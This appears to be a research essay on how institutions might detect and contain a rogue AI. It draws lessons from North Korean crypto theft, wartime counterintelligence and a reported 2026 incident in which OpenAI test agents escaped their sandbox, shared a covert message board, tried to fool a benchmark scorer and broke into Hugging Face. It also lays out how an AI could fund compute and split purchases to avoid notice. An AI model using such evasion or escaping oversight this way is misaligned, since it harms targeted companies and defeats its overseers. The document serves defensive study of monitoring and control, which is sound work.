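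Russia has tried a cruder kind of exclusion on its own territory. Since May 2025 its authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet across whole regions, saying that Ukrainian drones use the mobile network to navigate. In some places phones can then reach only a list of approved websites. A shutdown restricts everybody, so nobody has to detect an intruder first. It would cut off an AI that relied on hijacked phones, but would hardly affect a server in a data center, which has a fixed line. Extending the approved list to fixed lines would hinder an AI much more, since its copies could no longer contact machines that weren't on the list. But it would also block most of what businesses use the internet for, and even a government at war has to weigh that disruption against the threat from an intruder it may not know about.

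## Has intense scrutiny kept North Korea from stealing and spending cryptocurrency?

Most of the world's banks refuse to deal with North Korea, which has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006 over its nuclear weapons. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency to get around this, while the FBI and several private companies trace what they take. This scrutiny has not stopped the thefts, which reached a record in 2026. It has sometimes kept the hackers from spending much of the money, depending mainly on which coins they took. A rogue AI would also have trouble opening a bank account, so it might turn to the same kind of theft.

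### From theft to cash

Cryptocurrency payments appear on a blockchain, a public record that many computers share. It shows how much money moved between which addresses, but not who owns the addresses. To steal from an address, a thief needs either its secret key or a way to get the key's owner to approve a payment. The richest targets are exchanges, companies where customers trade coins and often leave them for safekeeping.

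Thieves then have to turn the coins into something useful before anyone blocks them. Some coins are dollar tokens, whose issuers can freeze any wallet holding them, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so thieves try to swap into them quickly. To hide the trail, they use bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, and mixers, which pool many people's coins so that deposits are hard to match with withdrawals. Finally, a broker buys the coins for cash, or a supplier accepts them as payment for goods.

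Defenders can intervene at several points in this chain. Exchanges can guard their wallets better, and token issuers can freeze stolen tokens. Tracing companies such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs label thieves' addresses so that other exchanges can refuse deposits from them. Governments can sanction mixers and brokers, and police can seize their servers.

The last steps of laundering stolen cryptocurrency are the hardest to monitor. North Korean hackers rely more on Chinese-language services, bridges and mixers than other thieves do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) adds that the proceeds can also pass through organized crime, human couriers and cash, which leave no record on a blockchain.

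### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether in a wallet that required several people to approve each payment. On February 21, 2025, hackers emptied it, taking about $1.5 billion. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) describes how they had compromised the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit used. From there, they altered the software that Bybit's staff used to approve payments. The staff thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. They noticed the problem only after the money had gone to the thieves' addresses, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

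Requiring several people to approve the payment did not help, because they all relied on the same altered software. AI companies that require two people to approve access to model weights could have the same problem if an AI changed what both people see on their screens.

The FBI publicly blamed North Korea on February 26, five days after the theft, and published a list of the thieves' addresses. It calls the group TraderTraitor, and the Wilson Center places it within North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. Despite this scrutiny, Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said on April 21 that only 3.8% of the stolen $1.4 billion (about $54 million) had been frozen. Investigators had lost track of another 27.6% (about $390 million). They could still trace the remaining 68.6% (about $960 million) but had not recovered it.

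At the end of April, German authorities seized the servers of eXch and about €34 million in cryptocurrency. They said the exchange had handled part of the money stolen from Bybit. By then, the thieves had had more than two months to use eXch and similar services.

### Binance, October 2026

TraderTraitor's next record theft was four times as large. On October 29, 2026, it took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and then found more points of entry, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The hackers' tools deleted themselves and their traces as they went.

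The response was much faster this time. Tether, which issues the largest dollar token, froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and its competitor Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The FBI named North Korea two days after the theft. By November 23 the US government had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46% of the total, compared with less than 4% two months after the Bybit theft.

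Practice and closer cooperation probably explain some of the improvement, but the kind of coins stolen explains more. The Bybit hackers stole mostly ether, while the Binance hackers also took $1.8 billion in dollar tokens that issuers could freeze. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a committee with emergency powers over one blockchain, froze additional funds. The next day, the hackers still held $2.4 billion, all in coins that no issuer can freeze, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

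The hackers moved this money quickly. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds, so a wallet that passed an exchange's check could hold stolen money a few hours later. Several trading platforms told investigators that they were decentralized and could not block anyone. Other services may be unwilling to block stolen funds. *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) reports that the operator of a mixing service called Kruw refused to do so.

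Even so, on November 22 about $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack, and Elliptic had traced only $149 million in bitcoin to mixing of this kind, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The comparison with TRM's $2.4 billion is rough because coin prices change, but it suggests that most of this money had not yet reached a buyer, as large sums are hard to sell under intense scrutiny.

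North Korea may have been paid anyway. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has tracked its hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers almost immediately, in exchange for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If he is right, the wallets that investigators are watching hold the launderers' money, and freezing it hurts North Korea only later, when the launderers offer less for the next theft.

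### The totals, and who counts them

Until 2024 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on how North Korea evaded sanctions. *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026) cites the panel's estimate that hacking cryptocurrency brought in half of the country's foreign-currency income. Russia, which was by then using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it, but the new team has no UN mandate. The war in Ukraine weakened scrutiny of North Korea by giving Russia a reason to protect it.

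The team's second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and remote workers. It described how foreign brokers, many of them in China, turned stolen coins into cash, and how North Korea used dollar-pegged tokens to trade in military equipment and raw materials such as copper. Some purchases therefore never pass through a bank.

Private companies publish the most recent figures. They trace payments from the addresses that received the stolen coins and link them to earlier thefts or to wallets that governments have identified. After the Binance theft, for instance, Chainalysis saw the money mix with coins stolen the month before from another exchange, Bitget. The companies usually value coins at their price when the theft happened.

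| Period | Estimated North Korean theft | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | Monitoring Team |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | Monitoring Team |
| 2025 | at least $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs |
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025) reports Chainalysis's total for 2025 as a 51% increase, which implies the $1.3 billion for 2024. The half-year figure for 2026 comes from a July 2026 report by RYT9, a Thai news site. The companies' estimates differ somewhat. TRM counts $12.8 billion since 2017, while Chainalysis counts $13.2 billion since 2021, a larger sum over a shorter period, so they must attribute or value some thefts differently.

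The Binance theft accounts for most of the 2026 total. Without it, TRM's figure would be about $1 billion, roughly half of what Chainalysis recorded for 2025. The theft also inflates a much-repeated average. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, cites Chainalysis data showing that the average loss per attack rose from $51 million in 2021 to $186 million in 2026. Dividing TRM's total by that average gives about 40 attacks, and the 39 other than Binance would have averaged only about $27 million. This estimate is approximate because it mixes two companies' data, but the ordinary North Korean theft does not seem to have grown.

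Better security may therefore have kept most thefts small, but that matters less because North Korea does not need steady earnings. Lee puts the Binance theft at 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product for 2025, so one success can make up for years of failures. An AI that needed to buy processors only once might also tolerate many failed attempts, provided that none of them led investigators to it.

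### Jobs under false names

North Korea also earns money from thousands of programmers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false or borrowed identities and send most of their pay home. The UN panel estimated that they earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. Some have also used their privileged access to enable large thefts, according to Chainalysis research reported by Fortune (2025).

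The workers need local helpers. DL News describes recruiters on freelance websites who look for people willing to lend a verified account, or to let a North Korean use their identity remotely, in exchange for 20% of the earnings. In the United States, helpers also run "laptop farms". An employer mails a work computer to what it thinks is the new employee's home, and the helper keeps it switched on so that the North Korean can control it from abroad while the company sees a login from an American address.

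US prosecutors have concentrated on these helpers because they can arrest them. Christina Chapman, who kept dozens of such laptops at home in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The scheme placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In June 2025 investigators searched 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. That November the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from five more people, whose schemes affected over 136 US companies.

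These cases suggest that hiring checks failed at several hundred companies, and that the workers were often exposed through their helpers. A house with laptops from dozens of employers is suspicious, but each employer knows only about its own laptop. A rogue AI could also do remote programming work, and it would need someone to receive the laptop, pass the video interview or open the bank account. Better image and voice generation might let it handle the interview alone. Someone would still have to keep the laptop at home, and the threat of prison would affect that person whether the client was a North Korean or an AI.

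### What one theft would buy

A thief who steals an amount *S*, loses a share *f* to freezes and pays launderers a share *c* of the rest can buy

*H* = *S* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *c*) ÷ *p*

processor-hours at a rental price of *p* dollars an hour. At the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for running one model, the whole $1.5 billion from Bybit would keep about 171,000 copies running for a year. Advanced processors usually cost more, and the best models need several at once, so the table assumes $3 per processor-hour. It also assumes that launderers take 30%, which is a guess.

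| What the thief can spend | Money | Processor-hours | Processors running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Bybit theft | $1.5 billion | 500 million | 57,000 |
| Bybit, after 4% frozen and the launderers' cut | $1.0 billion | 336 million | 38,000 |
| Binance, after 46% frozen and the launderers' cut | $2.4 billion | 800 million | 91,000 |
| 1% of the Bybit theft | $15 million | 5 million | 570 |

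If the price were $10 instead of $3, the figures in the last two columns would fall by 70%, but the first three rows would still represent an enormous amount of computing.

Sellers would notice anyone who tried to rent 57,000 processors at once. Few companies could supply that many, and they would negotiate a contract, ask about the customer's credit and probably want to meet someone. The AI could divide the order among 1,000 accounts, but each would still spend $1.5 million a year, enough to interest a salesperson. With 10,000 accounts, each would rent about six processors for $150,000 a year and look like an ordinary small business. But the AI would then need 10,000 plausible customers with separate identities and means of payment, and cloud providers' customer checks might catch some of them. If the accounts shared a billing pattern or behaved alike, a provider that caught one might be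 able to find many of the others.

The smallest purchase in the table is the most worrying. An AI that lost 99% of what it stole could still rent 570 processors for a year. Spread over 100 accounts, that is about six each, so no seller would have an obvious reason to ask questions. The model that copied itself from server to server in the tests by Air and colleagues fits on a single high-end processor, so several hundred copies could run at once. Taking 46% of a thief's money, or even 90%, is therefore much better protection against a country funding missiles than against an AI renting a few hundred processors.

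### A thief without a country

North Korea has advantages that a rogue AI would lack. Its hackers, like China's, are out of reach of foreign police, so they can keep working even if the FBI names them every year. The state can train students for years, wait out a failed operation and post staff abroad. It also has long-standing relationships with brokers, who advance money on stolen coins because they expect more business. An AI would have to find such brokers and persuade them to trust an unknown customer, although launderers presumably don't ask many questions, and the AI could offer a bigger discount.

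Being identified would also harm an AI more than it harms North Korea. Tracing a payment does not recover the fuel or machine parts North Korea bought with it. But processors rented by an AI stay in the seller's building, so if investigators traced the money to the AI's account, the seller could close the account within minutes and end whatever was running there. The AI would survive only if it had other copies that the investigation had missed.

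On the other hand, an AI might need to do less laundering. North Korea usually has to convert coins into cash or goods and get the proceeds to a country under sanctions. An AI could pay for computing directly, since some sellers accept cryptocurrency, and avoid the brokers, who are the easiest people to arrest. It might also be harder to identify. Investigators tied the Binance theft to North Korea partly by connecting the money to coins from an earlier theft, and an AI would have no such history until it had stolen two or three times.

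Speed would give an AI only a limited advantage, because ordinary programs already launder money faster than investigators can follow. Tom Robinson, Elliptic's co-founder, thought that the Binance laundering was automated under human supervision and did not involve an AI agent. A faster thief might have swapped its dollar tokens during the 37 minutes before Tether acted, but selling $1.8 billion of any asset that quickly requires buyers with that much money. Finding buyers would not be a problem for a thief that wanted only $15 million.

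An AI might gain more from running many copies of itself, because most of these thefts begin with deceiving a person. TRM analysts suspected in April 2026 that North Korean hackers were using AI tools in attacks that took weeks of targeted manipulation, and EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports similar suspicions about how the hackers choose victims. An AI could cultivate thousands of engineers at once, more than a few hundred skilled hackers could manage, although each conversation would give one more person a chance to report it.

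The defenses built against North Korea would catch some of this. Token issuers can freeze a wallet, and tracing companies can follow stolen coins, without knowing whether the thief is a spy, a criminal or a program. These defenses would do little about money that an AI earned honestly or stole in amounts too small for anyone to pursue. They also don't cover renting processors, the purchase an AI would most want to make. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that after the Binance theft, the FBI asked exchanges, tracing companies, trading services and the operators of blockchain computers to block the thieves' addresses. The request did not include companies that rent out processors. Asking them to check payments against the same addresses would take little effort, and a match would alert a company that can still turn the AI's machine off.

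## How well has wartime counterintelligence found hidden agents?

A misaligned AI might work for an institution that chose to install it, with its own account and permission to open the files it needs, whereas Chinese and Russian hackers mostly break in from outside. The AI's closest human counterpart is a spy on the staff. During the Second World War and the Cold War, counterintelligence services did far better against agents who had to enter a hostile country than against those who already worked inside.

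### How Britain controlled the German agents

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's security service, caught almost all the agents Germany sent to Britain. It turned many of them into double agents, who sent the Germans only what the British had approved. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He had chaired the committee that approved the messages and wrote the book in 1945 as an official report, so he was judging his own work. But the Allies checked German intelligence records after the war and found no reason to doubt him. The historian Christopher Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, counts 120 turned agents. That count may be too high, because Masterman mentions about 120 files and says many of the cases never developed.

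Controls on movement did much to help MI5 find German agents. In early 1940 a German could still visit England to sell a patent bandage. After France fell that June, the only ordinary routes into the country were through Sweden and Portugal, so MI5 had far fewer travelers to examine.

From January 1941, Britain sent most arrivals from friendly and neutral countries to a camp in a former school in south London. *Detention of Nonenemy Civilians Escaping to Britain during the Second World War* describes this camp. About 34,000 people passed through it. MI5 held fewer than 300 of them for longer and confirmed 50 as agents, and historians know of only three others who got past the interrogators. Agents therefore made up about one in 640 of the arrivals but at least one in six of the people MI5 held, which is a very good result given how rare they were. The screening relied on compulsory detention,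 and the average stay rose from one day in January 1941 to eleven in August 1942, partly because the interrogators were also collecting military intelligence.

The British could also read much of what the German service wrote to its agents. Their first important double agent was an electrical engineer code-named Snow, who had been spying for Germany since 1936. When war broke out, they arrested him and set up his German transmitter in his prison cell. From his messages they learned the frequencies, hours and headings that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, used on the air. By April 1940 British codebreakers were beginning to read the Abwehr's simpler ciphers, according to HistoryNet, and in 1941 they regularly learned from the decrypts that agents were about to arrive. An intercepted German message also exposed two Norwegians who had passed interrogation at the London camp and joined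 Norway's forces in Britain.

Each controlled agent made the next one easier to catch. More than 25 agents landed in the autumn of 1940, mostly by parachute or small boat, with forged identity papers that the Germans had based on information from the controlled agent Snow. If the Germans gave a new agent an emergency contact in Britain, MI5 almost always controlled that contact already. In return for a promise to spare his friend's life, one captured parachutist told MI5 that the friend would follow him. The friend became the double agent Tate, who radioed Hamburg until the day before the city fell in May 1945.

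One parachutist, ter Braak, apparently escaped detection. He took lodgings in Cambridge in early November 1940 and killed himself there about five months later. His identity card contained five gross errors, but it did not give him away. He never made contact with the Germans, and Masterman thinks he killed himself because his money had run out. A rogue AI that escaped notice could likewise stop running if it could not pay for processors.

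For much of the war, MI5 did not realize how successful it had been at finding German agents. It assumed that Germany had other agents who could check the double agents' reports, and Masterman thinks this caution wasted opportunities for deception. Decrypted German messages helped settle the question because they showed which reports Berlin received and believed. People hunting a rogue AI would face the same uncertainty. Even after catching 50 copies, they would have little idea whether others remained unless they could also read the copies' messages to one another.

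Masterman credited the success to wartime conditions rather than British cleverness. He concluded that spying on an enemy country is difficult in wartime and catching spies is comparatively easy, because everyone is suspicious, officials check papers constantly, and an agent can hardly send a report without risk. He thought the reverse was true in peacetime, when a patient spy is very hard to catch and the authorities cannot act on suspicion alone. No official has stated the wartime argument more directly, though Masterman was thinking of agents from abroad.

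### The Soviet agents in the same war

MI5 was much less successful against the Soviet Union. In June 1940 it recruited the art historian Anthony Blunt, who was already working for Moscow. According to Andrew, Blunt supplied a very large amount of intelligence and ran another agent inside British military intelligence. In 1943 Moscow decided that the intelligence was too good to be true and that Blunt and four other British spies must be part of a deception. It did not trust them again until a few months before the Normandy landings. Probably only one person in MI5, Roger Hollis, suspected Blunt during the war, and Blunt did not confess until almost 20 years after it ended.

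The methods that caught the Germans could not catch Blunt. MI5 itself had given him access to its secrets, and he had not slipped across a border, used forged papers or reported to the Abwehr.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had strict security and many investigators. According to a declassified official history quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, such as when a contractor left a classified file at a train station. Yet Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass went unsuspected while they passed secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post in *AHF*.

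Fuchs was a German who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. According to *Spies*, a history page from Los Alamos, he began spying in Britain and came to the laboratory with the British Mission. The Americans therefore relied largely on Britain's judgment of him, and a refugee from the Nazis would have looked fairly safe during a war against Germany. The project also practiced compartmentalization, telling each person only what the job required. This gave little protection against Fuchs, because his job was to work on implosion, the method used to set off the Nagasaki bomb. He gave sketches of that bomb to a courier, Harry Gold. Hall was the project's youngest physicist, so there was very little in his past to check.

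Wartime investigators could not always prosecute the spies they identified. In *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, Klehr and Haynes describe how the FBI and the Army identified Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist, as a Soviet spy and watched the officer who controlled him. But the investigators had little hard evidence, and a trial would have exposed the project. Hiskey was never tried for espionage and went on to teach chemistry in Brooklyn.

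These failures may have happened because the spies already had legitimate access, because they worked for an ally while the main search was for Germans, or both. A rogue AI inside an institution would have both advantages. The Cold War helps separate the two explanations, because by then the Soviet Union was the main enemy and Western services were looking for its spies.

### Reading old messages

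In February 1943 US Army codebreakers began to study Soviet diplomatic cables that the Army had collected since 1939, according to the Department of Defense's *Venona Story*. They deciphered the first message by 1946. The supposed diplomats in New York turned out to be intelligence officers reporting to Moscow about their agents. According to Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* (2017), a 1944 cable, one of the first that the codebreakers could read properly, showed that the Soviet Union had a source in the atomic bomb project. By 1948 the decrypts had revealed spies in virtually every major US agency of military or diplomatic importance.

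The program, called Venona, continued until October 1980 and recovered parts of nearly 3,000 cables, according to RealClearHistory's *Venona's Revelation of Soviet Spy Ring* (2019). *VENONA An Overview*, a National Security Agency paper, says the program identified more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence. Many of the discoveries came too late to prevent harm. The cables helped expose Fuchs, but only after he had given away the bomb design and returned to Britain to work at its nuclear laboratory at Harwell.

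Secrecy further limited the program because prosecutors could not show a decrypt to a jury without revealing that the United States was reading Soviet cables, and Hall never stood trial. The decrypts also confirmed the confession of Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet spy whom many people doubted, but the government did not release that evidence to the public until 1995.

Venona was possible only because people had kept messages that no one could yet read. Companies could likewise keep logs of what their AIs did, so that five years later a better program might detect suspicious activity that today's monitoring software misses.

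### Years inside the CIA and the FBI

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. The FBI arrested him on February 21, 1994. According to Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, he betrayed the names of agents working for the United States and its allies, at least ten of whom the other side killed or jailed. The CIA had plenty of warning, since colleagues had reported him for alcoholism and he suddenly had a lot of money. A profile titled *Ames* adds that in 1976 he had left a briefcase on a New York subway train with papers identifying a source. Deseret News' *CIA Chief Called Too Lenient in Ames Case* (1994) says his name often came up during the agency's search for a mole, a spy within its own ranks. Investigators found more than $1.3 million that he could not have earned honestly.

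Robert Hanssen spied for longer and was better placed to avoid detection, because he worked in counterintelligence at the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) dates his spying from November 1979 to his arrest in February 2001, with interruptions. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003) describes how he used the FBI's case-file computer system to find secrets and follow the bureau's efforts to catch spies like him.

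The FBI trusted its agents almost blindly and was reluctant to think that one of them could be the spy, according to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*. It also had few ways of tracking the documents Robert Hanssen took. Even after his arrest, agents could not immediately tell whether someone had read their sensitive computer files. Six years after the arrest, the bureau had a unit to look for such spies but had still not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behavior by its staff, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

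So hostility toward the Soviet Union was not enough to expose insiders quickly, even in services whose job was to find them. These cases do not show whether open war would have exposed them sooner. Masterman would have expected patient spies to succeed in peacetime, though Fuchs and Hall had also succeeded in wartime.

### What too much suspicion costs

James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence for 20 years, became convinced that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had placed a mole in the agency. His main adviser was a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn. A declassified CIA article describes how Angleton gave Golitsyn access to the personnel files of CIA officers to pick out possible moles. Angleton also asked him to assess other Soviet defectors, and Golitsyn rejected all of them.

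Golitsyn singled out 40 officers, and investigators looked closely at 14, according to Crime Library's *James Jesus Angleton*. They never found conclusive proof against anyone, but several officers lost promotions and pay rises. The CIA later asked one of its veterans, Cleveland Cram, to write a history of Angleton's staff. He expected it to take a year, but it took six and filled 12 volumes, according to The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018). The article calls the mole hunt disastrous. MI5 had a similar problem on a smaller scale when two of its officers convinced themselves that Hollis, who had probably suspected Blunt, was a Soviet agent too.

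A mistaken suspicion can also help the enemy directly. Qian Xuesen was a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech who had served on the US government's Scientific Advisory Board and questioned German scientists on its behalf. In the early 1950s he lost his security clearance because the FBI thought a gathering he had attended as a student was a Communist Party meeting. Popular Science's *Take it from history* quotes Caltech's statement that nobody produced evidence for the allegation. The government stopped him from leaving the country until August 1955, then let him go to China in exchange for captured American pilots, according to Caltech. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, called his removal "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In China, Qian helped to build the country's missile and space programs.

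A congressional report in 1999 nevertheless maintained that Qian had been a spy, and his supporters replied that it lacked evidence. At least one official accusation was impossible. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, found that a Defense Intelligence Agency briefing blamed Qian for taking Titan missile technology to China, but the first contract to develop the Titan dates from October 1955, the month after he left.

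### An AI with legitimate access

A background check has little to examine in an AI, which has no debts or relatives. Its developer knows far more about how it was made than any employer knows about a recruit, but cannot tell from the training data or the weights whether it will be loyal. Losing background checks may matter less than it seems, since the CIA had reports of Aldrich Ames's drinking and spending and did not act on them in time. An AI that wanted more resources might also leave signs comparable to a spy's sudden wealth, such as processors running at night for a job nobody had ordered.

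A more important difference is that an AI acting for itself has no handler to report to. Snow's radio, the Abwehr's ciphers and the Venona cables all exposed agents through communications, and Fuchs had to meet a courier. An AI that only wanted to weaken a security program or mislead the program's managers might never send an unusual message. It would have to communicate if it copied its weights out of the building or coordinated with other copies of itself, and those are probably the best moments to catch it.

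Employers can watch an AI in ways that no service could watch Hanssen. They can read its reasoning and record every file it opens and every command it gives, and another program can check all of this within minutes. An AI also has no private life outside work. If the FBI had kept and read such records, Hanssen would have struggled to explain his searches for signs of an investigation. But an AI that helps run the monitoring would be in roughly Hanssen's position, so its employer should keep the investigators' files on a system the AI cannot reach.

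Institutions can also set traps, for instance by exposing a password that a loyal AI would not use. MI5 tried something similar when it placed promising recruits where the Germans could find them, but the Germans almost never took them. Masterman thought this was because Abwehr officers valued only agents they had discovered themselves. An untouched trap is therefore weak evidence of loyalty, since an AI that ignores the password may have recognized the test. With an AI, though, investigators can vary the test and repeat it thousands of times on copies that do not remember earlier attempts.

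A company may run thousands of copies of one model. If one copy would betray the company in a certain situation, the others probably would too, which makes the model much more dangerous than a single spy like Anthony Blunt. Evidence against one copy is also evidence against all of them, whereas the unmasking of Klaus Fuchs gave no evidence about whether his fellow physicists were loyal.

Wrongly suspecting an AI should do less harm than wrongly suspecting a person. Suspending a model ruins no career and will not drive a missile designer to work for a rival. Investigators can therefore act on weaker evidence than they would need against a person, and the legal protections that Masterman thought made peacetime spy-catching hard do not apply. The obstacle is more likely to be commercial, because suspending a model stops all the work its copies were doing. The people who decide may also have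 staked their reputations on the model. Abwehr officers whose prestige and income depended on their agents defended them against almost any doubt, even when those agents were working for the British.

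## How were AI agents caught when they broke into real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, where the agents were outside intruders, shut them out in about two days. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, because the company had started them and they ran on its machines. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May but did not start shutting the agents down until July 19.

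### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents could still reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

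The trouble began earlier, during training, when an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. OpenAI's report does not mention any restriction that followed.

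On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The activity continued until the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory out late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorized administrator account and to programs the agents had installed. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and withdrew a password that many agents shared. But the leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the message board or its importance. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July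 8.

| Date (2026) | What defenders noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | No restriction reported |
| June 27 | A tool flagged scanning, and staff traced it to the test | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents controlled Artifactory | Rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later |
| July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face's software flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off access |
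| July 19 | A tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test the same day |

OpenAI's technical detection failed in some ways. The company had long used software to read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but mainly when the models wrote code for its staff, not in research runs like these. Its report lists no alert at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier, OpenAI had failed to act on what it knew. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, the responders already knew which agents were responsible and roughly what they were doing.

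OpenAI does not explain why it let the run continue. One likely reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking could have looked like part of the test. Staff may also have had too much data to review. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from US state attorneys general, quotes a report that the company ran several fast tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. It also quotes reports that an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

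OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to research runs. It claims that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning. But the June alert also reached staff, who left the test running while they were unsure. A new rule for staff may therefore matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This will disrupt research if most alerts are false, and staff under pressure to keep research moving may become too quick to dismiss them.

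Wartime alertness would have prevented the attack only if it had changed the June 27 decision. A security team hunting for foreign spies might have been relieved to learn that the scanning came from the company's own test. A rule to stop any program that leaves its permitted area, no matter who started it, would have worked better, and a company can adopt one in peacetime.

### Seven hundred attackers

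Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

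The agents were trying to raise their test scores. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI believes the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents organized themselves well. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board beforehand soon joined the attack, although they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Catching one such copy is a good reason to stop them all, and OpenAI had found several by June 27.

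METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, so most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but its estimate of how well the new monitoring would have worked deserves more caution.

### How Hugging Face noticed

The attack on Hugging Face began early on Saturday, July 11. The agents exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded data and used passwords that the site's users had accidentally made public. By late afternoon UTC, they were running commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator control over several groups of servers.

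Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI helped the company find the agents that broke into its systems. Those systems constantly record logins, programs and network connections. A language model sorts through the suspicious records to separate real threats from routine activity, and a combination of these signals exposed the break-in. This is a practical answer to the problem of false alarms, but the company has not said how many the system normally raises. The agents also made detection easier by taking thousands of actions in one weekend.

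Hugging Face then used AI agents of its own to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. The agents reconstructed the attack in hours, when people would usually have needed days.

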